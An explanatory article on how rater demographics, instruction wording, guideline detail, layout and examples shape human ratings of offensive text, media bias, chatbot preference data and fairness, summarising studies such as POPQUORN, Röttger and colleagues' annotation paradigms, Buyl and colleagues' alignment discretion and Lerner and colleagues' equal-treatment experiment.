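Education seemed to affect judgements of politeness but not of offensiveness. In another POPQUORN task, 506 people scored how polite they found work emails, and those with a college degree scored the same emails 0.15 points lower than those who had finished only high school. Pei and Jurgens again left out individual baselines. If including them increased the standard error as much as it did for offensiveness, the gap would still be about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so it may well be real.

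Black raters gave higher scores than white raters on both tasks, rating comments as more offensive and emails as more polite. Different people did the two tasks, so the pattern could be a coincidence. Or some groups may tend to use the higher end of a scale, whatever it measures. If so, a developer who reads every high offensiveness score as greater offence would overestimate how much the groups disagree.

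### When the text concerns the rater's own group

Averages over a whole dataset can hide differences that appear only for certain texts. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues compared specialised pools of African American and LGBTQ raters to see whether identity affected ratings of toxic comments. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their finding that members of certain groups tended to rate content attacking their own group as more toxic. LGBTQ raters, for example, rated homophobic content as more toxic. In a dataset where few comments concern LGBTQ people, that difference would barely affect the overall average.

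Later work gives this pattern some support. Maurer and colleagues tested whether combinations of rater characteristics and text features affected scores in four datasets of harmful language. In D3, their results suggest that women may give higher scores to comments containing slurs related to prostitution, which mostly target women. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores but made little difference to younger raters' scores. The effects varied considerably between datasets, and when Maurer and colleagues split D3's raters into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general idea that groups may react differently to particular content than for any specific example.

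Demographic groups can disagree about which of two answers is better, which a difference in general strictness would not cause. This raises the question of whose rating should count. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of a group are typically well suited to judging whether a statement harms that group, because they would suffer most from it and have the most relevant experience. They are often a small minority of the raters, so a majority vote can easily override them. Members of the group may also disagree with each other, and the paper treats that disagreement as useful information too.

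### Similar answers to everyday dilemmas

Other research has found little difference between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in 2,262 short dilemmas, with ten people judging each. One action in each dilemma expressed one of four traits: assertiveness, empathy, impulsiveness or emotion regulation. In one dilemma, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit to being just as frightened, and nine of the ten raters preferred hiding the fear.

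Men and women chose the trait-expressing action at rates within two percentage points of each other on every trait. Raters from England and the US had identical rates for assertiveness and empathy, and differed by two points on impulsiveness and four on emotion regulation. The widest gap between sizeable groups was six points, on empathy. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the rates as consistent across groups but report no significance test.

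This evidence is useful because choosing the better advice is closer to what chatbot raters do than scoring insults is. But the rates are averages over hundreds of dilemmas. If men preferred the assertive action in half of them and women preferred it in the other half, the overall rates would match even though the two groups disagreed on every dilemma. The raters also came mainly from the US and the UK, so their similar answers do not contradict the differences that Saakyan and colleagues found across a wider range of cultures.

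### How much a group average reveals about one person

Two demographic groups can differ reliably in their average ratings even when a rater's group predicts little about that rater's own scores. In an invented example, two groups of 500 raters each score the same comments from 1 to 5. The raters' personal averages centre on 3.0 in one group and 3.4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both. The gap of 0.4 points is about eight times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

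Yet a random member of the higher-scoring group has a higher average rating than a random member of the other group only about 64% of the time. Guessing an average of 3.2 for every rater would typically be off by 0.82 points, and knowing each rater's group would reduce that error only to 0.80. Group membership explains about 6% of the variance in these averages, similar to the figures for DICES.

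The gap would still matter to a developer choosing a rater pool. If the group that gives lower scores made up nine-tenths of the pool instead of half, the average score would fall from 3.2 to 3.04. A developer can therefore have good reason to balance a pool even if demographics poorly predict each person's ratings.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its individual members. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues examined its relevance to rating, using a dataset that Kumar and colleagues had published in 2021. The full dataset contains 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 Americans rated for toxicity. Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model to predict whether each of a sample of 5,002 raters would call a comment toxic. It used one language model to process the comments for all raters, and a separate final layer for each rater, trained on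 that person's ratings.

The researchers then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the raters among the groups at random. The real gender groups did no better than the shuffled ones, though they should have if gender carried useful information. For women, accuracy out of 100 was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled groups. No difference was significant for any attribute.

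However, the model had already learned from an average of about 17 ratings by each person. Adding to those ratings the fact that a rater was a woman did not measurably improve its predictions. A developer has no earlier ratings from someone just hired, so the experiment does not show whether demographics might help predict a new rater's ratings.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics help predict individual ratings, using 2,614 raters from five datasets covering offensiveness, politeness, safety, sentiment and intimacy. They trained Llama 3, an open language model, to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number for the rater. For raters the model had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions, but ID numbers improved them much more.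 Adding demographics to the ID numbers did not substantially improve them further. For new raters, demographics barely helped.

Demographics probably helped the model predict the ratings of familiar raters, but not new ones, because a detailed description can identify a person. In POPQUORN's offensiveness data, the most common combination of gender, age, race and education (white women in their fifties with a college degree) described 17 people, and many other combinations described only one. Orlikowski and colleagues found large gains for people with a unique combination but no consistent gains for people with a common one. The model had apparently learned how particular individuals rate and used their demographics to recognize them. The researchers also mention the possibility that people with rare combinations have had more unusual experiences that affect their ratings.

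Fleisig and colleagues got a more favourable result with the Kumar dataset. Their model predicted scores from 0 to 4, with an average error of 0.88 points when it had only the text. Adding either raters' demographics or their answers to a survey about their online habits and opinions reduced the error to 0.79. Adding both reduced it to 0.69, 22% lower than with the text alone. Adding raters' ID numbers made the predictions slightly worse. Fleisig and colleagues suggest this may be because their language model made better use of descriptions in words than of arbitrary numbers.

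Part of this improvement may also come from the model recognizing individual raters. More than 91% of the full profiles, which combined demographics and survey answers, matched only one person. Fleisig and colleagues split the data by comment, not by rater, so most raters in the test set had probably appeared in the training set too.

Recognizing individual raters can't easily explain all of the improvement. A simpler model that used only race, types of social media used, and whether the rater considered toxic posts a problem had the same error (0.79) as the model with the full set of demographics, even though each possible combination of these three answers covered 31 raters on average. So there seems to be some general pattern to learn. But adding only race to the text gave no improvement (0.88), and adding only the opinion about toxic posts gave a slight one (0.87). The gain came from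 combining the answers, and it is not clear how much of it was due to demographics.

Maurer and colleagues also found that attitudes mattered more than demographics. They analysed three separate portions of the Kumar dataset, each with different comments and raters. Only two rater characteristics had a clear effect in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. Age, gender and race did not. In D3, the only characteristic with a clear effect on its own in both halves was how important the rater considered protecting vulnerable people from harm.

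The result for the Kumar dataset doesn't explain why one person objects to a comment and another doesn't. Someone who wants a comment removed will usually also call it toxic, so the two attitudes are almost a second rating of the same comment, and they show only that people are fairly consistent. The moral value in D3 is a better candidate for an explanation because it doesn't refer to the comment. Maurer and colleagues also used a deliberately cautious method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so they may have missed some real demographic differences.

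The prediction studies are compatible with the group differences that Saakyan and colleagues measured. If group membership explains a few per cent of the variance in ratings, that is enough to produce a reliable gap between group averages in a large sample, but too little to predict an individual rater's judgments well. A developer who recruits one rater to represent each group would therefore mostly be sampling individual differences, and would need enough raters from each group for those differences to average out.

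### What the samples can support

Few datasets have many raters from each demographic group. DICES collected 52 ratings per conversation, but dividing its 119 raters by country, two genders and three age bands would leave only about ten people in each subgroup. Of the 5,002 raters in the 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, 23 were non-binary, and the model's accuracy for them varied by six or seven points between runs. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone, so its failure to find a significant cultural effect is weak evidence that culture doesn't matter.

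Even a large sample of paid online raters may not represent the population they come from. POPQUORN's raters matched the US population on sex, age and race, but people who choose to rate text online for $12 an hour may differ from others of the same age and race in their politics, their income or how used they are to online insults. In international samples, raters with several nationalities may report whichever one pays the most, according to Saakyan and colleagues, who prefer to rely on country of birth or longest residence. Country is also a crude stand-in for culture because it hides regional differences. None of the eight datasets balanced its raters on all four of culture, age, gender and ethnicity.

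Researchers who test many groups will also find some differences by chance. POPQUORN's analysis of offensiveness compared 16 categories of rater with a reference group. Even if no real differences existed, 16 independent tests would have a 56% chance of producing at least one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Saakyan and colleagues corrected for this, and one result with a p-value of 0.045 no longer counted as significant.

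Such corrections do not help if some raters happened to receive unusual items. In a hate speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to texts with many misspellings and slang words. This apparent group difference came from how the project had distributed the texts. By coincidence, Hindu raters had received more of these texts, and they tended to consider them not hateful.

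The greatest uncertainty for RLHF is whether results on toxicity carry over to helpfulness. Nearly all the evidence on group differences concerns offensive or unsafe content, which is often about people's identities. Identity is less relevant to requests to fix a spreadsheet or summarize an article, although groups might still differ over tone, length or how direct an answer should be. The contrast between politeness and offensiveness in POPQUORN suggests that even closely related judgements can produce different patterns. Judgements of fairness and the effects on trained models also need separate evidence. Ali and colleagues studied the effects on models using ratings from the US and Germany.

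## How instructions change ratings

Studies of group differences usually give all raters the same instructions and compare the groups. Other experiments randomly assign comparable raters to different instructions, so a reliable difference in average ratings must come from the instructions.

Instructions can affect ratings by defining the term that raters are judging, ranking criteria that conflict, giving raters examples to imitate, adding information about who wrote the text, or telling raters whose point of view to take.

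Changing the order of priorities in the instructions can reverse a rater's preference. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One reply tells the user to see a doctor now and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes. The other says the user is perfectly healthy and recommends relaxing and getting enough sleep. If the instructions put referral to experts first and accuracy second, a rater should prefer the reply that mentions the tumour. If they put reducing anxiety first, the same rater should prefer the reassuring one. This reverses the stored preference and the sign of the reward gap, even though the rater's opinions and care are the same. Someone who reuses the data later can't tell which order of priorities produced the preference.

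### The rater's own view or someone else's standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the distinction between descriptive instructions, which ask raters for their own views, and prescriptive instructions, which ask them to apply someone else's standard. Differences between raters count as information in descriptive projects but as a problem to fix in prescriptive ones.

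A researcher who wants to know how much people disagree about hate speech needs descriptive instructions, while a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither type better in general, and both are hard to use well.

A descriptive project has to decide whose views to represent, and may then need dozens or hundreds of raters for each item. One project collected ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Because there is no correct answer to check against, it is also hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a mistake. Taking a majority vote discards the differences the project set out to record.

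The people running a prescriptive project have to choose which belief to encode, and they have to write rules for cases nobody has seen yet. Raters then need training and time to look things up. In return, disagreement between raters becomes useful, because it means that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap.

Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets follow neither a descriptive nor a prescriptive design properly, because their creators never decide whether they want raters' own opinions. Some early preference data for chatbots has this problem. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that it largely let raters use their own intuitions about what helpfulness and harmlessness meant when it collected its early data on them. That is close to a descriptive design, which invites raters' own opinions, but developers use such data to train one model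 with one set of behaviours.

To show how much the choice of instructions matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20. All the raters labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
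| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. It is low for the descriptive group because one label was much more common than the other, so raters answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time.

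Raters in the control group answered the prescriptive question using a short definition, yet they agreed no more than people giving their personal view. Disagreement in both groups also tended to fall on the same posts. The definition apparently left so many cases open that raters fell back on their own opinions. A developer who adds one sentence defining "harmful" may therefore believe that the instructions are prescriptive when the ratings still mostly reflect personal opinion.

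The 94% agreement shows that raters followed the guidelines, not that they, let alone the public, consider those posts hateful. A rater who finds a post harmless should still label it hateful if it meets the written criteria, and doing so raises the agreement. Another company could write the opposite rule and quite possibly get equally high agreement on the opposite labels.

If raters disagree less after they get better instructions, developers can't tell from that alone whether the instructions cleared up a misunderstanding or the raters set their own values aside. One way to find out would be to ask each rater both whether an item breaks the rule and whether they personally object to it.

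### Different definitions of the same word

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, varied the meaning of a definition separately from its length. Each of 354 people in the US rated six news articles, drawn from a set of 300, for four kinds of bias. For each kind, the researchers took three concepts from existing research and wrote a short and a long version of each. The long versions added explanation and examples without changing the underlying idea. Each rater saw only one of the six versions.

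The concept in the raters' definition affected ratings most for linguistic bias. Three groups rated "linguistic bias" in the same collection of articles on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice, 3.40 when it was about using grammar to hide or emphasize who did something, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The largest gap between definitions was about 0.3 points for gender bias and about 0.2 for political and contextual bias.

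Definition length had a significant effect only for linguistic bias, where long definitions raised the average from 3.24 to 3.50. Raters found all the definitions about equally clear, so confusion is unlikely to explain the differences between concepts.

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines greatly changed the ratings. Those guidelines helped raters decide between the two labels, whereas Wessel and colleagues' extra text only explained an idea already in the short version. Longer instructions probably help only if they settle cases that raters would otherwise have to settle themselves.

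Even raters who had the same definition often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. So a definition can reliably shift the average rating across many articles even when the rating of any one article is very uncertain.

Raters reopened the definitions of linguistic and contextual bias about 21% of the time, compared with 6.5% for gender and political bias. People seem to rely more on a definition when they don't already have a firm idea of what the term means. If that also holds when people rate chatbots, instructions should matter more for a term like "appropriately warm" than for "rude".

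Instructions also affect AI judges. Wessel and colleagues gave the same definitions to four language models, and in nearly every comparison the models' ratings changed more than people's did. GPT-4o's average rating for linguistic bias differed by 1.47 points between concepts.

### Layout and examples

The arrangement of questions can change ratings even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American raters to five versions of a task. In each version, three raters judged each of 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language.

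Raters who saw both labels on one screen, with a "neither" option, found hate speech in 26.8% of the tweets and offensive language in 51.6%, the lowest rates in the experiment. Raters who judged all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language found the most hate speech (33.5%). Those who did the two passes in the opposite order found the most offensive language (59.0%).

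In the versions with two passes, raters applied each label less often when it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second pass. The one-screen version needs fewer clicks, which may be why they suspect it is the most common in practice, but it also makes a label easier to overlook. A developer who wants ratings of both helpfulness and harm has to choose between the same layouts. The experiment is a reason to test them, though it can't show which yields the most accurate ratings.

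Examples in instructions can shape what people write because people can copy them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 datasets that test language understanding. Workers had written the test questions after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed a single word pattern, and so did about 61% of the workers' questions. In one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, as did nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

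Workers' questions may share a pattern with the examples because such questions come naturally in the task. To check, Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without examples for two of the datasets. The pattern was much rarer without examples, which supports the idea that workers had copied it. Providing more examples did not necessarily help, since some of the datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many examples.

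These workers were writing text, not rating it, so the percentages don't apply directly to ratings. The result applies most clearly to the part of training where raters write model answers for a chatbot to imitate. When rating, people might reward an answer for resembling the example marked "excellent", even in features unrelated to quality. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a large and varied pool. This could prevent a shared bias towards one example, but it would give raters less uniform guidance.

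### Information about the speaker

Instructions can also give raters facts that the text alone doesn't reveal. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect whose ordinary expressions can look rude to people who don't speak it. Models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told raters a tweet's dialect, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

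The simplest explanation is that the information about dialect corrected raters' misreadings. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, distinguish disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that remains because people hold different opinions. The dialect result suggests that some ratings that look like opinions about offensiveness come from missing context. However, mentioning dialect may have made some raters worry about seeming prejudiced, which would also lower the rate of offensive labels. Asking raters to explain in their own words what each tweet meant could help separate the two explanations.

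Telling raters about a chatbot's user can help them judge its answers, because an answer that is patronizing to a nurse may suit a frightened patient. But it also lets them apply stereotypes about people like the user.

### Whether instructions change the gaps between groups

If instructions affect some groups of raters more than others, how much a pool's composition matters depends on the instructions, so developers can't decide whom to hire separately from what to tell them.

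Suppose that under descriptive instructions, which ask raters for their own views, one group calls 50% of comments offensive and another calls 30% offensive. A pool split evenly between the groups gives an average of 40%, and a pool with nine-tenths from the more lenient group gives 32%, a difference of eight percentage points. Now suppose that prescriptive instructions, which give raters detailed guidelines, bring the groups to 38% and 36%. The same change in recruitment then moves the average by less than one point, from 37% to 36.2%.

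Instructions could also widen disagreement between raters. For example, guidelines might tell raters to excuse a slur when members of the targeted group use it among themselves. Raters who recognize that usage could apply the rule, while others would keep marking the posts as hateful.

In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had people from four demographic backgrounds mark the arguments in the same documents under four different guidelines. The size of the gaps between groups varied widely with the guideline. This is good reason to expect that instructions interact with the makeup of the rater group. But the study can't show how large the interaction would be when raters choose the better of two chatbot answers, because that is a different task from spotting arguments.

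After allowing for the definition used, Wessel and colleagues estimated that raters' political orientation and attitudes to gender changed ratings by no more than 0.10 points. The gap between definitions of linguistic bias was 0.8 points. On this evidence, a developer studying media bias should worry about the definition before the raters' politics.

If the limit of 0.10 applies to each step of the political scale, which ran from 0 to 7, the most liberal and most conservative raters could still differ by up to 0.7 points. A small average effect also doesn't rule out an interaction between raters' politics and the definition they were given. Conservative raters might give higher scores under one definition and lower scores under another, and these differences would cancel out in the average.

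These results are consistent with the findings on demographics. The definitions accounted for 4.4% of the variance in ratings of linguistic bias and about 1% or less in ratings of the other kinds of bias. Most of the variation came from the articles, the individual raters and chance, as it did in the studies of demographic groups.

### Evidence from preference data

Most controlled experiments on instructions concern hate speech, offensive language or media bias. Few have varied the instructions raters follow when they compare chatbot answers. In one exception, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of having people check preference data, then measured how well reward models trained on the resulting data did on a set of benchmarks.

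In the simplest version, raters saw only the conversation and two answers. In another, they also saw a task description, the qualities a user would want, and guidelines written for that pair of answers. The full version added detailed rules for different kinds of task and let raters use search engines and AI assistants, though they remained responsible for the final choice. The same raters worked on each version, with a different but similar set of answers each time.

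The starting reward model scored 71.0. The simplest version raised this to 71.4, the version with added guidelines to 72.1, and the full version to 74.2. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so differences in the data could account for most of the 0.7 points between the simplest version and the one with guidelines. The full version's gain is much harder to explain that way. Some of it probably came from letting raters look up facts and test code, rather than from telling them what to value.

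The benchmarks also favour this approach, because many of them test whether a reward model can recognize a correct answer. About three quarters of the pairs in the Skywork data were objective. For such questions, following a good checking procedure is better than giving a personal impression. The experiment provides much less evidence about questions on which informed people disagree.

Other projects have raters check answers against a rubric. For *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, a set of legal tests, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked annotators with legal knowledge to write a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer. A program or an AI model then scored candidate answers, and the researchers paired answers whose scores were clearly different. A person checked each pair against the rubric, and the researchers kept only the pairs where that person agreed with the automatic scores about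 which answer was better.

In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, human agreement was about 79%, which is respectable for long legal answers. But there was no comparison group without rubrics, so it's unclear how much the rubrics helped. The researchers had already removed the pairs on which the person and the automatic score disagreed. A rater could veto a pair but not reverse it, so the final data contains no case where human judgement overruled the score.

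### Who makes the value choice

The case for detailed guidelines is strong when responses can be right or wrong. Guidelines can stop raters from rewarding confident errors, and they make ratings more consistent. In early trials, Liu, Zeng and colleagues also noticed that reward models tended to learn superficial features such as formatting when the training data mixed pairs expressing opposite preferences. They call this observation under-studied and report no figures.

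One objection to guidelines is that they only move the value choice from the raters to whoever writes the guidelines. In the Skywork project, language models drafted guidelines for each pair of answers, and people checked and edited them for the most carefully verified data. The raters, who numbered fewer than 20 and included some of the researchers, then applied those guidelines instead of stating their own preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this may not fully capture minority preferences. They also prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs when a rater couldn't tell which answer was better. All of this makes the data cleaner but leaves less of the material on which people's values differ.

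Without guidelines, whoever happens to be in the rater pool makes the choice, and nobody writes it down. Röttger and colleagues count visibility as an advantage of prescriptive instructions, since people can read a written rule and challenge it. But outsiders can do this only if companies publish the rules, and many companies' rules have become known only through leaks.

It makes sense to match the instructions to the question. Raters checking whether a program runs should follow a procedure. On a contested moral question, a developer could first collect the views of a broad pool of people, then openly write a rule using those views as evidence. If one vague question about which answer is "better" mixes following a procedure with giving personal views, it is hard to tell whether a rating expresses the rater's values or the company's.

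Another option is to store the criterion with each preference. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark by having annotators write several criteria for each prompt and choose the better answer under each one, so the same pair of answers could have different winners. A reward model tested on this data has to score the answers by the stated criterion. This makes the role of the instructions explicit, but someone still has to choose the criteria, in this case three doctoral students in computer science. The team discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting preferences, so the benchmark records how preferences differ between criteria but not how people disagree when using the same one.

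### The discretion that remains

Even careful guidelines leave decisions to raters, because principles conflict and no list covers every case. Buyl and colleagues call this freedom "alignment discretion" and compare it with the discretion of judges. Raters normally record only a choice, though, whereas judges usually have to give reasons and their rulings can be appealed.

To measure this discretion, they examined Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset of safety preferences. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, from Collective Constitutional AI, a project on involving the public in choosing a chatbot's principles. For every pair of answers, they asked GPT-4o which answer better followed each principle, allowing it to choose neither. The result for a pair could be:

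- consensus, if at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other;
- conflict, if different principles favoured different answers;
- indifference, if no principle favoured either.

Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of response pairs. Unless the list of principles also ranks them, raters have to decide these cases themselves. Raters have even more freedom when no principle favors either response.

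Human raters also went against the principles in 28.9% of the pairs where these were in consensus in Anthropic's data, and in 14.4% of such pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which is too strong because the raters had not worked from these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged which answer followed them. Other AI models also disagreed with GPT-4o's consensus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of cases in Anthropic's data. Some of the human raters' disagreements were probably careless, while others may have followed a reasonable principle that wasn't on the list.

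Buyl and colleagues counted how often the raters' choice matched each principle when principles conflicted. They gave each principle a priority using the formula that links reward gaps to preferences. For example, if one principle wins 65% of its conflicts with another, its priority is about 0.62 higher. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty ranked high, while being helpful and protecting free speech ranked low, which fits the data's purpose of reducing harm.

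These priorities describe the raters as a group. A 65% win rate could come from individual raters wavering, or from two groups of raters who each choose consistently but disagree with each other, so the data can't establish that individual raters use their discretion inconsistently.

PKU-SafeRLHF also shows how ratings vary with the question, because it records separately which answer raters considered better overall, more helpful and safer. The priorities behind the helpfulness choices put about 26% of pairs of principles in a different order from the overall choices, and those behind the safety choices did so for about 32%. Changing the question therefore changed which principles took priority, in data of the kind that developers use to train chatbots. This supports the idea that one word in the question can determine how raters rank principles, although it wasn't a randomized experiment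 on wording.

Longer guidelines can't eliminate raters' discretion. As Buyl and colleagues point out, adding principles gives raters guidance on more pairs of responses but also creates more conflicts between principles. Narrowing the principles reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered. Ranking the principles can settle some conflicts in advance, but a strict ranking with safety first would let a trivial gain in safety outweigh a large gain in helpfulness. OpenAI avoided this in its InstructGPT instructions by asking raters to weigh the size of each difference, which again required judgement.

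Developers can record how raters interpret their instructions. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't keep track of which guidelines they rely on, and proposes storing the relevant guidelines with every label. A developer could then see which rules raters interpret differently and, after changing a rule, find the ratings that depended on it. But raters would need more time for each item, and some might choose an answer first and then look for a rule to justify it.

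## Asking raters to score fairness

"Fair" is as open to interpretation as "helpful". A developer who asks raters to score how fairly an output treats people or groups has to define what the score should measure. If the instructions don't define it, raters will use their own definitions, and not all will use the same one.

### What a fairness score could measure

In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) asked 57 employees of a multinational company to score answers for fairness, defined as judgement "free from favoritism, discrimination, self-interest, or prejudice". A rater could look for prejudice within a single answer. In one sample prompt, a user says their company prefers younger programmers and asks whether the chatbot supports this.

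A rater could instead judge whether two matched cases get equal treatment. Under the principle of individual fairness, a system should treat cases alike if they are alike in the relevant respects. In 2012 Dwork and colleagues expressed this as a limit on how far treatment may differ:

difference in treatment ≤ L × difference between the cases

The constant L sets how strict the rule is. Suppose a moderator can only delete a comment (1) or keep it (0). The difference in treatment is then 0 or 1, so any two comments that differ by less than 1/L must get the same decision. The formula doesn't determine how to measure the difference between two comments, but raters can help by judging which pairs are alike.

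Fairness can also mean balance between viewpoints. *Less Is More?* (2025), a study of AI summaries of opinions, compares two summaries of evenly balanced material. One has one positive and four negative sentences, and the other has three positive and four negative, so the second is fairer in this sense.

These meanings can produce different scores for the same case. In an experiment described below, one comment asks what town somebody lives in and how many Muslims live there, and another asks the same about Lutherans. A chatbot moderating a forum might delete the comment about Muslims and keep the one about Lutherans, explaining that the deleted question may have been innocent but may also have been meant to single out a religious group. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rater might give this explanation a 5 for freedom from prejudice and a 4 for balance, since it mentions both readings, but give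 the chatbot a 1 for equal treatment because it kept a nearly identical comment. Another rater, who hears a threat only in the question about Muslims, wouldn't consider the cases alike and might give a 5 for equal treatment.

A rater who saw only the explanation for the deletion could not have given that score of 1. This is a general problem with scoring answers one at a time. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes research by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, who found that hedging, politeness and negative framing in AI career advice differed between demographic groups. Suppose a chatbot hedges in 30% of its answers to men and 50% of its answers to women. Each hedged answer may look sensible, so raters who read the answers one at a time can't notice the gap. They would need to compare answers to matched prompts that differ only in the user's gender. One pair would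 be weak evidence, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. Detecting a gap of this size would take at least 50 answers per group.

Candello and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that a comparison changes fairness scores. An AI model rewrote answers to remove harmful content, and participants scored the rewritten answers for fairness or relevance, first without the originals and then alongside them. Scores fell significantly the second time. Seeing the original may have made people more critical, but nobody rescored an answer without it, so scoring a second time might have been enough to lower the scores.

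When comparing the two versions on fairness, participants picked the rewritten one 88% of the time. The odds of picking it were 85% lower for non-native English speakers, which would fit rates of roughly 78% for them and 96% for native speakers. Each person judged only three fairness examples, so the exact gap is uncertain. Participants also marked answers down for grammatical mistakes, and at least one of the rewritten answers was barely grammatical. A fairness score can therefore partly reflect how well an answer is written.

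Guidance can change which idea of fairness people apply. In *Utility on the brain* (2025), participants considered how an employment agency should allocate places with job coaches. Those given an ethical framework, with questions about the benefits to each group and what people deserved, chose different measures of fairness from those without one.

### An experiment on equal treatment

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) studied judgements of individual fairness, whereas most of the evidence on group differences in earlier sections concerns single texts. It started with pairs of online comments from a 2022 project by Dorner and colleagues, which had automatically rewritten each comment to mention a different group. From 6,902 pairs that already had ratings, Lerner, Ash and colleagues removed those that were not really similar, then selected the 1,500 on which people disagreed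 most.

The measure of disagreement was 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each answer. It is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.5 if raters split evenly between two answers, and 0.75 if they split evenly between four. The median for people's own views was 0.56 in the new data, compared with 0.20 in the earlier data.

The researchers recruited 1,000 raters in the US, half through Prolific and half through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each judged 20 pairs, and each pair received at least ten judgements. Raters imagined a content moderator and chose one of four answers:

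- it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other;
- deleting comment A would be more justifiable;
- deleting comment B would be more justifiable;
- it would be justifiable to delete either one without the other.

Raters then guessed how the average American would answer. For most of the analysis, Lerner and colleagues called the first answer "unfair" and merged the other three into "not unfair". This gave them enough data in each category, but it also grouped raters who would rather delete the comment about Muslims with those who would rather delete the one about Lutherans.

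The table shows each group's odds of answering "not unfair" relative to a comparison group. A number below 1 means the group more often wanted the two comments treated alike. Brackets mark differences that were not significant.

| Raters | Compared with | Own view | Guess at the average American's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
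| Republicans | Democrats | (1.10) | 1.13 |
| Did not finish high school | College graduates | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Finished high school only | College graduates | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| White | Non-white | (0.94) | 0.91 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | (0.94) | 1.25 |
| Men | Women | (1.01) | (0.97) |

Most of the differences are modest. If 45% of college graduates answered "not unfair", about 39% of people with only a high school education would do so, because their odds were 0.79 times as high. If the comparison groups for independents and older raters also started at 45%, the figures would be 40% for independents and 41% for older raters. The largest effect, for people who did not finish high school, is based on about seven people.

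Race and LGBTQ+ identity had significant effects only on raters' guesses about what the average American would want. White and non-white raters did not clearly differ in what they themselves considered fair, but white raters were more likely to guess that the average American would want equal treatment, and LGBTQ+ raters were less likely to. LGBTQ+ raters' guesses matched their own views 73% of the time, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 90% for people over 67. A developer who asked only what most people would think could therefore find group differences that barely exist in people's own opinions.

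Lerner and colleagues' description of their age result contradicts their table. They write that younger raters were more likely to want equal treatment themselves and less likely to think the average American wanted it. Both statements are the reverse of the odds in the table. Their descriptions of race, education and political independents all match the table, so the error is probably in the sentences about age. Their published data would allow anyone to check.

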